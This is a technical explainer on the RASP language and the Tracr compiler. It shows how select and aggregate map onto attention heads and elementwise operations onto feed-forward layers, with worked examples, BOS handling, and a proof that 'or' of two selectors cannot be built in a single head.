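# RASP primitives and how they map onto attention heads and feed-forward layers

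## What RASP is and the parts of a transformer it describes

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language for describing what a transformer can compute. The transformer is the neural network architecture behind today's large language models. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) so that each operation matches something one part of a transformer can do. A RASP program for a task, such as sorting a list, is therefore a reason to think a transformer could do the task, and we can work out from the program how large a transformer would be enough.

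RASP was developed to give researchers a simple abstract machine for reasoning about transformers. Recurrent neural networks, the main sequence models before the transformer, already had one in the finite automaton, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. A recurrent network works in much the same way, reading one token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) at a time and updating an internal state after each one. Researchers had extracted automata from trained recurrent networks and used automata to analyse what such networks could do in practice. For transformers, they had theorems about computational power, but to show that a transformer could handle a task, they had to construct one by hand and explain which dimension of which vector held which intermediate result. Bhattamishra and colleagues did this in 2020 for a simplified bracket-matching task, and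 Weiss and colleagues rewrote the same construction as a RASP program of about twenty lines.

### The transformer encoder

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation. RASP describes the encoder.

An encoder takes in a sequence of n tokens and keeps one vector for each position throughout. Each of its layers (six in the original transformer) updates all the vectors in parallel. The computation therefore proceeds layer by layer, whereas a recurrent network works through the input token by token.

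Before the first layer, the model looks up a learned vector for each token, called the token embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The model needs the position vector because nothing else in the encoder carries information about token order.

Each layer then has two parts. The attention part is the only place in the whole network where information moves between positions. It consists of one or more attention heads. A head multiplies the vector at each position i by three learned matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, and then computes:

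```
score(i, j)  = q_i · k_j / √d_k
weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i, m))
output(i)    = Σ_j weight(i, j) · v_j
```

Here d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that the network becomes hard to train. The score is also called the attention logit. The second line is the softmax function, which turns any row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues combine all three lines, for all positions at once, into softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V.

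Suppose one query's scores against three keys are 0, 0 and 0.69. Their exponentials are about 1, 1 and 2, so the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the values at the three positions are 10, 20 and 30, the head outputs 22.5. Because the weights always sum to 1, the output is a weighted average of the values, and a head cannot directly add them up. Much of the ingenuity in RASP programs is in working around this limit.

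A layer runs several heads in parallel (eight in the original transformer), each with its own matrices, so different heads can gather different information. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which presents a compiler from RASP programs to transformer weights, uses a convenient notation in which the layer adds together a separate contribution from each head.

The other part of a layer is the feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron):

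```
FFN(x) = max(0, x·W1 + b1)·W2 + b2
```

The feed-forward layer applies the same function at every position, using only the vector at that position as input. In the original transformer, this vector had 512 entries. The layer's first matrix expanded it to 2,048 entries, and the second reduced it back to 512.

Both parts add their output to the vector they work on rather than replacing it. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. It serves as the network's memory, because later layers can read what earlier layers added. Vaswani and colleagues also rescale the vector after each addition, a step known as layer normalisation. Lindner and colleagues omit this step from their compiled models.

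The difference between an encoder and a decoder that matters for RASP is that any position in an encoder can attend to any other, while position i in a decoder can draw only on positions up to i. A causal mask enforces this limit by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. Language models that write text use this kind of masking and run in a loop, adding each newly predicted token to the input for the next run. Slides for a practical session on *Thinking Like Transformers* (2025) separate the loop from the model, because the model alone never changes the length of a sequence and returns five outputs for five input tokens.

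### Tokens, indices, s-ops and selectors

A RASP program starts from two sequences. On the input "hello", `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. These represent the token and position embeddings.

Strictly speaking, `tokens` and `indices` are functions. Each takes an input sequence and returns a sequence of the same length, and any function of this kind is an s-op, short for sequence operator. Programs build new s-ops from existing ones. For example, `3*indices` is an s-op that returns [0, 3, 6, 9, 12] on "hello". A constant such as 1 counts as an s-op with the same value at every position. S-ops are usually easier to think about as the sequences they return, and Weiss and colleagues mostly present them that way.

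The language has one other kind of object, the selector. A selector takes the input sequence and returns an n-by-n matrix of true and false entries, which records the positions that each position will draw on. The operation `select` builds one from a key s-op, a query s-op and a yes/no test on pairs of values, in that order. On "hey", `select(indices, indices, <)` gives:

```
              key 0   key 1   key 2
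query 0         F       F       F
query 1         T       F       F
query 2         T       T       F
```

Rows are queries and columns are keys. Row 2 is true in its first two columns because 0 and 1 are less than 2. The 2021 paper is inconsistent about this convention. A formula in its overview defines the entry in row i and column j as the test applied to key i and query j, which would flip this matrix over its diagonal. But the paper's worked examples treat rows as queries. Averaging the values [1, 2, 3] over each row of the selector gives [0, 1, 1.5] in the paper (RASP fills in 0 where a row selects nothing), whereas the flipped matrix would give [2.5, 3, 0]. Rush and Weiss (2023), in a blog post also titled *Thinking Like Transformers*, explicitly state that rows are queries.

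### A three-line program on "hello"

Lindner and colleagues use a short program as their running example. It computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". With "l" in place of "x", it reads:

```
is_l       = (tokens == "l")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_l)
```

The first line compares each token with "l" and gives [0, 0, 1, 1, 0], where 1 means true. This operation is elementwise, so the result at each position depends only on the values already at that position.

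The second line builds a selector. Key j passes the test for query i when j is at most i, so each position selects itself and everything before it:

```
         h   e   l   l   o
h        T   F   F   F   F
e        T   T   F   F   F
l        T   T   T   F   F
l        T   T   T   T   F
o        T   T   T   T   T
```

In the third line, `aggregate` averages `is_l` over the true entries in each row of the selector. The row for "h" selects a single 0 and the row for "e" selects two 0s, so both average 0. The row for the first "l" selects 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3. The row for the second "l" has two 1s among four values, which gives 1/2, and the row for "o" has two among five, which gives 2/5. The result is [0, 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5].

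A feed-forward layer can do the comparison in the first line. The other two lines together describe one attention head, where the selector is the pattern of weights and `aggregate` is the weighted average. The head has to come after the feed-forward layer because it can average the `is_l` values only once they are in the residual stream.

| In RASP | In a transformer |
|---|---|
| `tokens`, `indices` | token and position embeddings |
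| an s-op | a value held in the residual stream at each position |
| an elementwise operation | a feed-forward layer |
| a selector | the attention pattern of a head |
| `select` followed by `aggregate` | one attention head |

Lindner and colleagues say that most of these matches hold "roughly". For example, a selector either includes a position or leaves it out, while a real head can give 0.7 of its weight to one position and 0.3 to another.

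### What the restrictions copy

RASP lacks a good deal that a programmer would expect, and most of what is missing is missing from the encoder too.

RASP has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others. A six-layer encoder puts every input through the same six layers, whatever its length. Bubble sort in its usual form, which keeps sweeping through a list until nothing is out of place, therefore cannot be written in RASP. A RASP sorting program has to find every token's final position in a fixed number of operations. Weiss and colleagues point out that some transformer variants can repeat their layers as often as needed, but RASP does not model them.

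Selection in RASP is pairwise, meaning that whether a query selects a key depends only on the values at those two positions, just as an attention score is the product of one query and one key. A single selection therefore can't pick out the nearest earlier "l", because whether an "l" is the nearest depends on what lies between. A program would have to number the l's first and then match on the numbers. RASP is slightly stricter than a real attention head in this respect. Softmax weights each key relative to the others, so a real head can pick out the key with the highest score. Weiss and colleagues had to imagine an extra operator to capture this for one of their bracket programs.

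Averaging is the restriction that most often confuses newcomers. The average of any number of 1s is 1, so a program can't measure the length of an input by sending a 1 from every position. RASP's `length` instead sends a 1 from position 0 and a 0 from everywhere else. For an input of length n, the average is then 1/n, which an elementwise operation can invert. Rush and Weiss, who reimplemented the language in Python, sum instead of averaging for simplicity. They warn that their version may therefore underestimate the number of layers a real transformer needs by a factor of two.

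The output of the `length` program also depends on RASP modeling an encoder, in which every position can attend to the whole input. On "hello" it returns 5 at every position. Under a causal mask, position i can average over only the first i + 1 positions, so the same program returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Lindner and colleagues added a causal mode to their version of RASP and note that programs generally need to be adapted for it. The fraction program above works unchanged because it uses no later positions.

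RASP puts almost no limit on elementwise operations, because a large enough feed-forward layer can approximate practically any function. It also works with symbols and exact numbers, so a program doesn't show how wide the vectors would have to be. RASP covers only tasks that a person knows how to program, and Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a good language model in it.

### Cost, and whether training agrees

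For any RASP program, one can work out on paper, from the language and the architecture, which operations need their own attention head, which can share one, and how many layers the whole program needs. Tracr produces the actual weights. Because researchers know in advance which algorithm the resulting models implement, they can use them to check whether their tools for analysing networks recover it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists two collections of RASP programs that serve as benchmarks for this, one of 121 programs and one of 86.

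A RASP program gives only an upper bound on the size of transformer a task needs, because there may be a smaller solution that the program's author missed. Gradient descent, the procedure that sets a network's weights during training, doesn't use the program and may produce a different solution. To test whether trained transformers need the size their programs called for, Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of that size, then smaller ones, and checked whether accuracy fell.

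Even a perfect match in size would not show that the trained network runs the same algorithm. This question matters for much of the later theory, which uses the RASP family to predict when a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. Theorists conjecture that it will if the task has a short program, and the natural explanation would be that the network has learned something like that program. Yang and Chiang introduced a counting version of the language, C-RASP, in 2024, and *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls it the standard formalism for studying decoder-only transformers. The most direct evidence so far on what trained networks learn comes from Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), who worked backwards from small trained transformers to programs in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers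 to RASP*. They often recovered a short, readable program from models that handled longer inputs than they had trained on, but failed to recover one from models that could not.

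## Select and aggregate as one attention head

Together, `select` and `aggregate` describe one attention head: `select` sets the weights and `aggregate` takes the average. In symbols, with a key s-op k, a query s-op q and a test p, `select(k, q, p)` is true in row i and column j when p(k_j, q_i) is true. `aggregate(S, v)` then returns one value for each row of the selector S:

```
row i has no true entries            →  the default value
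row i has one true entry, column j   →  v_j, unchanged
row i has several true entries       →  the average of v_j over those columns
```

An example from Lindner and colleagues happens to hit all three cases. On "abc", `select(indices, [1, 0, 2], <)` compares the keys 0, 1 and 2 with the queries 1, 0 and 2. Aggregating the values [10, 20, 30] over it gives [10, 0, 15]:

```
              key 0   key 1   key 2     result
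query 1         T       F       F         10
query 0         F       F       F          0
query 2         T       T       F         15
```

The default is 0 unless the programmer passes a different one to `aggregate`. The rule for a single true entry matters only for symbols, since the average of one number is that number. RASP assumes that every symbol has a numerical code, but the average of the codes for "h" and "y" is not a letter. Weiss and colleagues therefore return a lone value unchanged, which lets a program move letters around without converting them to numbers and back. For example, `select(indices, 1, ==)` makes every position select position 1, and aggregating `tokens` over it turns "hey" into "eee".

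### Tracr

Weiss and colleagues described the scores a head would need to imitate a selector: strongly negative for unselected pairs, and higher and roughly equal for selected ones. They left the weights that would produce these scores outside the scope of their paper. Lindner and colleagues supplied them in 2023 with Tracr, which calculates every weight directly from the program, with no training. They compiled programs for all the tasks in the RASP paper, though they had to rewrite a few. So, at least for these tasks, RASP programs correspond to real transformer weights. Tracr doesn't show whether training would ever arrive at such weights, and Lindner and colleagues claim only that a network could in principle learn them.

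Tracr needs two facts that a RASP program leaves open: the vocabulary and the maximum input length. Once the user fixes both, every s-op has a finite number of possible values, and Tracr lists them before it builds anything. (The list sometimes includes values that never come up.) It then reserves a separate block of dimensions in the residual stream for each s-op. There are two ways to store a value in its block:

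- A categorical encoding has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. With the vocabulary a, b, c, the token "b" becomes [0, 1, 0]. This is known as a one-hot vector.
- A numerical encoding has a single dimension, which holds the number itself.

S-ops are categorical unless the programmer marks them as numerical. Tracr translates the program into an intermediate language called Craft before producing the final weights. Every dimension in Craft has a label, such as `tokens:a` or `indices:1`, so the compiler can fill in a matrix by label and leave the bookkeeping until the end. Lindner and colleagues compare Craft to assembly language.

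### Turning a yes/no test into a matrix

Tracr describes a head with two matrices. If x_i is the residual stream vector at position i, written as a row, then:

```
logit(i, j) = x_i · W_QK · x_jᵀ
output(i)   = Σ_j weight(i, j) · x_j · W_OV
```

The query-key matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices and includes the division by √d_k. The value-output matrix W_OV combines the value matrix with the output matrix, which writes the result into the residual stream. Because W_QK and W_OV have separate functions, `select` can be implemented in W_QK and `aggregate` in W_OV.

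Multiplying W_QK by a one-hot vector on each side picks out a single entry, so the logit for a query with value a and a key with value b is the entry in row a and column b. To build a selector, Tracr sets that entry to 1 if the pair passes the selector's test and to 0 otherwise. This works for any test on a pair of values because every pair has its own entry.

Take `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` with the vocabulary a, b, c. The relevant block of W_QK is:

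```
            key a   key b   key c
query a       1       0       0
query b       0       1       0
query c       0       0       1
```

On the input "aab", the logits are [1, 1, 0] for each "a" and [0, 0, 1] for the "b". On "abc", each position has a logit of 1 with itself and 0 with the others. The block of weights is the same for both inputs. It has a row for each possible value, while the selector has a row for each position in the input, though the two are easy to confuse, especially when both are square grids of 0s and 1s.

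Tracr accepts only categorical queries and keys. A test like equality wouldn't work on numbers stored in a single dimension. For any query, the logit would be a linear function of the key, so the largest or smallest key would always have the highest logit. With a query of 2, key 2 could never have a higher logit than both key 1 and key 3.

### Making the softmax behave like a selector

Logits of 1 and 0 don't produce the right weights by themselves. If a row selects one key out of three, the exponentials are about 2.72, 1 and 1, so the selected key gets a weight of 0.58 and the other two get 0.21 each. The unselected keys should get no weight, but together they get more than 40%.

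Tracr fixes this by multiplying W_QK by a constant called the inverse temperature, which is 100 by default. A selected key then has a logit of 100 and an unselected key has a logit of 0, so the ratio between their weights is e^100, or about 3 × 10^43. The selected keys all have the same logit, so if there are w of them, each gets a weight of 1/w with negligible error, as averaging requires.

The size of the gap matters because every unselected key still gets a little weight, and these weights add up. With a gap of 5, one selected key among 10 unselected ones gets about 94% of the weight, but among 1,000 it gets only 13%. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)*, argue that softmax in general can't stay sharply focused as inputs grow. Compiled models avoid this problem in practice because the gap is so large and the maximum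 length is fixed in advance. A trained network has no such guarantee, so a head that seems to select cleanly on short inputs may spread its weight across unselected keys on long ones.

### Empty rows and the BOS token

A row that selects nothing is harder to handle. All its logits are 0, and the softmax weights must still sum to 1, so every position would get an equal weight and the head would average over the whole input, as if the row had selected everything. Lindner and colleagues point out in Tracr's documentation that the only alternative to handling this case specially would have been to accept that behaviour, which RASP programmers would not expect.

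Tracr instead requires a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the front of every input and gives it half the logit of a selected position. With the default scaling, a selected position has a logit of 100, BOS has 50 and an unselected position has 0. The weights come out as follows:

| The row selects | Weight on each selected position | Weight on BOS | Weight on each unselected position |
|---|---|---|---|
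| one position | 1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| two positions | 1/2 | 1 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| nothing | none to weight | 1 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

The entries of 1 and 1/2 are slightly too high, but the error is too small to show up in ordinary computer arithmetic. BOS gets almost no attention weight when at least one position in the row is selected, and almost all of it when none is.

To put this into the weights, Tracr uses two dimensions: `one`, which holds a 1 at every position, and `tokens:bos`, which holds a 1 only at the BOS position. An entry of 1/2 in row `one` and column `tokens:bos` of W_QK gives every query a logit of 1/2 with BOS and adds nothing to its logits with other keys. Scaling by 100 turns the 1/2 into 50. The construction assumes that the BOS position holds nothing except these two 1s, so no other part of W_QK can change the BOS logit.

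The `tokens:bos` row of W_OV then holds the default value, which the head outputs when all the attention weight is on BOS. A row of zeros gives RASP's usual default of 0, and nonzero entries encode other defaults.

None of this appears in the RASP program, where BOS has no index and position numbers start at the token after it. Tracr can also raise the entry from 1/2 to 1, which gives BOS the same attention weight as each selected position and makes it useful for counting.

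Lindner and colleagues chose this design for practical reasons, but they note that trained models sometimes do something similar. Many heads in language models put much of their weight on the first token or another fixed position, called an attention sink. One of several proposed explanations is that softmax weights must sum to one and so cannot all be zero, which is the same constraint that Tracr had to work around.

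### Working through frac_prevs

Tracr's `frac_prevs` is the three-line program from the "hello" example with "x" in place of "l". It marks the x's in an s-op called `is_x`, then averages `is_x` over the selector `prevs`, which selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.

Lindner and colleagues run the compiled model on "bos x a c x". The model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: five for positions, six for tokens (including BOS and a padding token) and one for the constant `one`. The other two hold the numbers `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which both start at 0.

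A feed-forward layer first writes `is_x`, which is 1 at the two x's and 0 elsewhere. The attention head comes next. Its query and key are both `indices`, so the test `<=` fills a five-by-five block of W_QK with 1s wherever the key is no larger than the query. There are 15 such pairs. After scaling, W_QK has 15 entries of 100, one entry of 50 for BOS, and zeros everywhere else. On this input, the logits are:

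```
              bos     x      a      c      x
query x        50    100     0      0      0
query a        50    100    100     0      0
query c        50    100    100    100     0
query x        50    100    100    100    100
```

The softmax turns these into weights that are, for all practical purposes, exact fractions:

```
              bos     x      a      c      x
query x        0      1      0      0      0
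query a        0     1/2    1/2     0      0
query c        0     1/3    1/3    1/3     0
query x        0     1/4    1/4    1/4    1/4
```

The value-output matrix for this head has a single nonzero entry, a 1 that carries `is_x` into `frac_prevs`. Across the columns, `is_x` is 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The first "x" gets 1. The "a" gets half of 1 plus half of 0, which is 1/2. The "c" gets 1/3, and the last "x" gets 1/4 + 1/4, which is 1/2. The output is [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2], the correct result for the program. The `frac_prevs` dimension was 0 beforehand, so adding the head's output to the residual stream stores it unchanged in that dimension.

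The head also produces a value at the BOS position. The BOS query has no index, so its only nonzero logit is the 50 for attending to itself, and the head outputs the default value of 0 there. The model's user ignores that position.

(The compiled model also contains an attention layer before these steps and a feed-forward layer after them that do nothing, because Tracr always builds layers in a fixed order.)

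### Why numbers average and categories don't

In `frac_prevs`, the head averages numbers, and an average such as 1/3 is the intended result. Averaging categories, however, can produce a value that isn't a category. Suppose a head gives equal weight to an "a" and a "b", whose one-hot vectors are [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0]. It outputs [1/2, 1/2, 0], which isn't the code for any token, so a later operation defined only for "a", "b" and "c" has no rule for it.

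When the same head selects only one position, it gives that position's vector a weight of 1 and copies it intact. A transformer therefore needs no extra mechanism to follow RASP's rule of passing on a lone value unchanged. Tracr accordingly allows a head to carry categorical values only if it never attends to more than one token. The programmer has to ensure this, for example by matching on positions, which are all different.

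The mixed vector [1/2, 1/2, 0] would still be useful to a real network because it shows that half the selected tokens are a's and half are b's. A RASP program can compute the same information, but only as numbers and for one token type at a time, as `frac_prevs` does for "x".

Tracr's published code can average only 0s and 1s, because its rule for listing the possible values of an average doesn't cover other numbers. So the [10, 20, 30] example is valid RASP that Tracr won't compile as written. The general construction doesn't have this limit, since the same W_OV entry would average any numbers.

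### The cost in width

One-hot vectors are simple but use many dimensions, because each possible value needs its own. Positions alone take as many dimensions as the maximum input length. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of up to 1,000 would need more than 51,000 dimensions to hold its input, while the original transformer had 512. Tracr also reserves each s-op's block of dimensions through all the layers, even when only one operation reads it.

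A RASP program works on inputs of any length, but each transformer compiled from it works only up to the maximum length the user chose. Raising that limit requires wider vectors but no additional heads or layers.

Lindner and colleagues tested how much of the residual stream's width was necessary. They inserted one learned matrix that compressed the stream into fewer dimensions whenever the model wrote to it and expanded it whenever the model read from it. They froze all the other weights and trained this matrix to reproduce the final output and the output of every layer. They compressed the `frac_prevs` model from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss, but its performance got worse below 6.

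When they compressed it to 8 dimensions, the matrix dropped the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which the program does not have to distinguish. The dimensions for "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly stayed separate, while the positions overlapped. Interpretability researchers call this overlap superposition. It works here partly because each token has only one position, so the position codes are never active together.

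The compressed version of a compiled sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to one variable, which the compressed model no longer seemed to store as a one-hot vector. The model therefore doesn't need all the extra width the compiler gives it, and even a small amount of training can replace the compiler's encodings while keeping the answers correct.

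### What causal masking changes

Tracr lets heads attend in both directions by default, as in RASP, but it can compile models with a causal mask. The mask sets every selector entry above the diagonal to false. A programmer can run the program in causal mode first to check what the masked model should output.

The mask makes the index comparison in `prevs` unnecessary for `frac_prevs`. If that comparison were replaced with a test that always passes, each position would still average over only itself and the positions before it.

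The causal mask removes necessary entries from other selectors. For example, `select(indices, indices + 1, ==)` makes each position attend to the next one, so under the mask every row is empty and `aggregate` returns the default everywhere. The compiled head also returns the default, because BOS comes before all the other tokens and the mask never hides it. The mask would hide a default token at the end of the input from every earlier position.

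## Combining selectors with and, or and not

Each selector so far has compared one key s-op with one query s-op. Many programs need a condition on two things at once, such as "the same token, and earlier in the input". RASP lets programmers write such conditions by joining selectors with `and`, `or` and `not`, which act separately on each entry of the matrix. For example, Weiss and colleagues use this selector to find out whether a token has appeared before:

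```
prev_copy = select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <)
```

On "aba", only the last "a" selects anything, and what it selects is the first "a".

If two parts of W_QK each score a query-key pair, the attention head adds the scores. It has no Boolean operators for combining them. Huang and colleagues built this into D-RASP, the dialect they use to describe trained transformers. Its selectors hold real numbers, and the only way to combine them is to add them before the softmax.

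In an appendix to the Tracr paper, Lindner and colleagues work out which Boolean operators a head can reproduce by adding scores and then applying a softmax. They start from Tracr's logits before scaling, which are 1 for a selected pair and 0 for an unselected one.

### Not, and, nor

To implement `not`, a programmer can replace the selector's test with its opposite, so that `==` becomes `!=`, or the compiler can flip the sign of every entry in the selector's matrix. With the sign flipped, pairs that the original selected have a logit of −1 and all other pairs have 0, so the softmax gives more weight to the pairs that the original left out. BOS needs a logit between these two values, so it gets −1/2.

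For `and`, the compiler adds the two matrices. A pair that passes both tests has a logit of 2, and every other pair has 1 or 0. BOS goes at 3/2. For `prev_copy` on "aba", this gives:

```
              key 0 (a)   key 1 (b)   key 2 (a)     BOS
query 0 (a)       1           0           1         3/2
query 1 (b)       1           1           0         3/2
query 2 (a)       2           1           1         3/2
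```

After scaling, the bottom row has logits of 200, 100 and 100, with BOS at 150. Key 0 outweighs BOS by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, and gets practically all the weight. In the other two rows, no key has a logit of 2 before scaling, so BOS gets practically all the weight and the head returns the default value. The same method works for longer chains. With three selectors, a pair that passes every test has a logit of 3 before scaling, and the BOS logit is set to 5/2.

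An early draft of the Tracr paper claimed that `and` was impossible for selectors with different inputs. The draft required the logits themselves to be 1 for selected pairs and 0 for the rest, which would mean multiplying the two scores, and a head can't do that. But the logits can take three values as long as the softmax reduces them to two. A user of the forum LessWrong pointed out the mistake, and Lindner and colleagues corrected the final version.

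Adding scores also works for `nor`, which selects the pairs that fail both tests. Flipping the signs of both selectors' scores before adding them gives 0 for those pairs and −1 or −2 for the rest. Flipping only B's sign gives "A and not B".

### Why "or" fails

In ordinary logic, `not` and `and` are enough to build every other operator, and "A or B" is the negation of "A nor B". But the compiler can't get the matrix for `or` by flipping the sign of the matrix for `nor`, because −(−A − B) is A + B, the matrix for `and`.

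Take the selector "same token, or position 0", which Weiss and colleagues use in their code for `selector_width`, RASP's operation for counting how many positions each row selects. Adding the two matrices gives these logits on "aba":

```
              key 0 (a)   key 1 (b)   key 2 (a)     should select
query 0 (a)       2           0           1         keys 0 and 2
query 1 (b)       1           1           0         keys 0 and 1
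query 2 (a)       2           0           1         keys 0 and 2
```

The middle row is correct because no key in it passes both tests. In the other rows, key 0 passes both and key 2 passes one. These two keys should each get half the weight, but their scaled logits are 200 and 100, so key 2 gets only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and the head behaves as if the program had used `and`.

Scaling the logits down wouldn't help. A logit of 2 outweighs a logit of 1 by the same factor as 1 outweighs 0, so any scaling that gives 2 and 1 similar weights also gives similar weight to the unselected keys, whose logit is 0.

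The underlying problem is that the head applies the softmax last. `not` produces logits with two levels, so the compiler can apply another operator to the result. `and` and `nor` produce logits with three levels, which become a yes/no pattern only in the attention weights, when the head can no longer flip a sign.

### The lemma on "or"

Perhaps some cleverer matrix than A + B would work. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in general, none does.

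Their lemma depends on a property of tests. Call a test separable if it amounts to one condition on the query and another on the key, such as "the query is a vowel and the key is a digit". Every query that selects anything then selects the same keys. Equality is not separable, because "a" selects a's and "b" selects b's. (Lindner and colleagues call separable tests rank-1, after the rank of their matrix of 1s and 0s.)

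The lemma assumes that selectors A and B read their inputs from separate blocks of the residual stream, and that any value in one block can occur with any value in the other. Suppose a single head reads only those blocks, and its attention weights approach an equal split over the keys selected by "A or B" as the inverse temperature grows. Then at least one selector is constant (always true or always false), or both are separable. This holds for any value of the BOS logit.

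To see why, write the query as qa + qb and the key as ka + kb, where the letters a and b mark the parts that A and B read. If the A part of the key changes from ka to ka′, the logit changes by:

```
change = qa·W_QK·(ka′ − ka)ᵀ + qb·W_QK·(ka′ − ka)ᵀ
```

Suppose B is not constant, and choose qb and kb so that the pair passes B. The head must then select the key whatever its A part is, so the change must be zero. This holds for every qa, so the first term must be the same for every qa.

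Now choose qb and kb so that the pair fails B, which leaves the decision to A. The first term is still the same for every qa, and the second doesn't involve qa at all. So the head ranks the keys in the same order for every qa. Since the selected keys are the ones at the top of this ranking, any two values of qa that select something must select the same keys, and A is separable. Swapping A and B gives the other half of the lemma. (Lindner and colleagues' printed proof sets the first term to zero, which doesn't follow, but the argument only needs it to be the same for every query.)

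### Two ways around it

If both selectors use the same key s-op and the same query s-op, the programmer can merge them into a single test. "Same token, or the key is an a" becomes one block of W_QK:

```
            key a   key b   key c
query a       1       0       0
query b       1       1       0
query c       1       0       1
```

The pair "a" and "a" passes both tests but has only one entry, so it counts only once. The merged selector needs no extra width or depth. Merging also works when one selector compares its key with a constant, as here. Tracr's published code supports Boolean operators only in simple cases like this. It leaves out even the version of `and` that works for different inputs, because further operators can't use the result.

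When the selectors' inputs differ, an earlier feed-forward layer can combine them into a single s-op that holds a pair of values at each position, such as ("b", 4) for a "b" at position 4. The head then compares these pairs in a single test, so it can implement any Boolean combination of the selectors.

The width grows by one dimension for every possible pair of token and position. Three tokens and three positions make 9 pairs, but 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions make 50 million. The keys and the queries may each need a block of this size, and the feed-forward layer that builds the pairs needs an internal entry for each one. Lindner and colleagues regard this as an obstacle to scaling such constructions very far.

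Combining selectors this way can also add depth. Attention comes before the feed-forward part within a layer, so a head that reads the combined s-op can't be in the first layer. A head that would be in a later layer anyway may need no extra depth if the values to combine are computed early enough.

Some later dialects of RASP keep `or` and can still be compiled into transformers. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) introduces B-RASP, which allows any Boolean combination of yes/no facts about the query and the key. Yang and colleagues prove that every B-RASP program that recognises a language has an equivalent transformer, but each head in that transformer attends to exactly one position, so it never has to split its weight evenly. The theorem shows what such transformers can compute but does not guarantee that they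 will be small. For instance, Yang and colleagues show that any program can be rewritten to test only the key, but the new program may be exponentially longer.

### "Same token, or position 0"

The lemma rules out this selector for a single head, because "same token" is not separable and "position 0" is not constant. Lindner and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the reasoning behind their lemma gives a short direct proof. The proof doesn't need separate blocks and covers any first-layer head that reads the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding.

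Huang and colleagues show that the logit of such a head is a sum of four scores, one for each pairing of the query's token or position with the key's token or position. For a fixed query, these reduce to two: a score for the key's token plus a score for the key's position. Take the query to be an "a" at position 2, and consider two inputs:

- On "aaa", the query should select all three positions. Positions 0 and 1 therefore need equal logits, and since they hold the same token, their position scores must be equal.
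- On "bba", the query should select positions 0 and 2 but not position 1. Positions 0 and 1 again hold the same token, and their position scores are equal, so their logits are equal too. The head can't select one and leave out the other.

The same inputs rule out the selector "the key is an a, or position 0". Both of its tests are separable, a case Lindner and colleagues left to future work. The proof assumes that there is no layer normalisation between the embeddings and the head, or that it acts linearly, as Huang and colleagues assume. Ordinary layer normalisation rescales each position's vector by an amount that depends on the token and position together, so the two scores would no longer simply add.

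The proof also limits how well a head can approximate the selector. Position 0 must outweigh position 1 by the same factor on both inputs, but the selector requires a factor of 1 on "aaa" and an infinite one on "bba". Suppose the head uses a factor of 10, and also gives a matching token 10 times the weight of a non-matching one. On "bba" the weights are 0.48, 0.05 and 0.48, close to the correct 1/2, 0 and 1/2. On "aaa" they are 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, when each should be 1/3.

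The difficulty disappears if every input starts with the BOS token §. Only position 0 then holds §, so the selector becomes a single test on tokens, "same token, or the key is §". Weiss and colleagues trained a one-head transformer to count tokens in such inputs, using only the answers as training targets, and its attention pattern closely matched the selector.

Without BOS, a feed-forward layer can compute a key s-op that holds "first" at position 0 and the token everywhere else. The selector is then "the key equals the query's token, or the key is first". The key needs only one more dimension than the vocabulary, far fewer than a full set of token-position pairs would need, but this approach still moves the head to the second layer.

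### The effect on size estimates

RASP's compiler calculates how many layers and heads each program needs. It counts aggregations but not Boolean operators on selectors. For counting tokens without BOS, it gives one layer with two heads, one of which uses the selector "same token, or position 0". No single first-layer head can produce that pattern exactly, so the program as written needs one more layer than the compiler calculates.

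A transformer of this size may still be able to do the task. The best of four that Weiss and colleagues trained reached 99.97% accuracy. It may have approximated the selector or used another method. For example, a head that attends equally to the whole input can collect the proportion of every token at once, without `or`.

Weiss and colleagues also trained a transformer to imitate the attention patterns of their sorting program, which uses `or` to break ties between equal tokens. The transformer reached 99.0% accuracy, and its patterns looked much like the program's. But the input they plotted, "§fedcbaABCDEF", has no repeated tokens, so the comparison can't show whether the head learned to break ties.

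## Selector width: how an averaging head can count

RASP's `selector_width` operation returns, for each position, how many positions a selector chose. With the selector "same token", it counts how often each token occurs, so "hello" gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. Weiss and colleagues use it in their programs for counting and sorting tokens.

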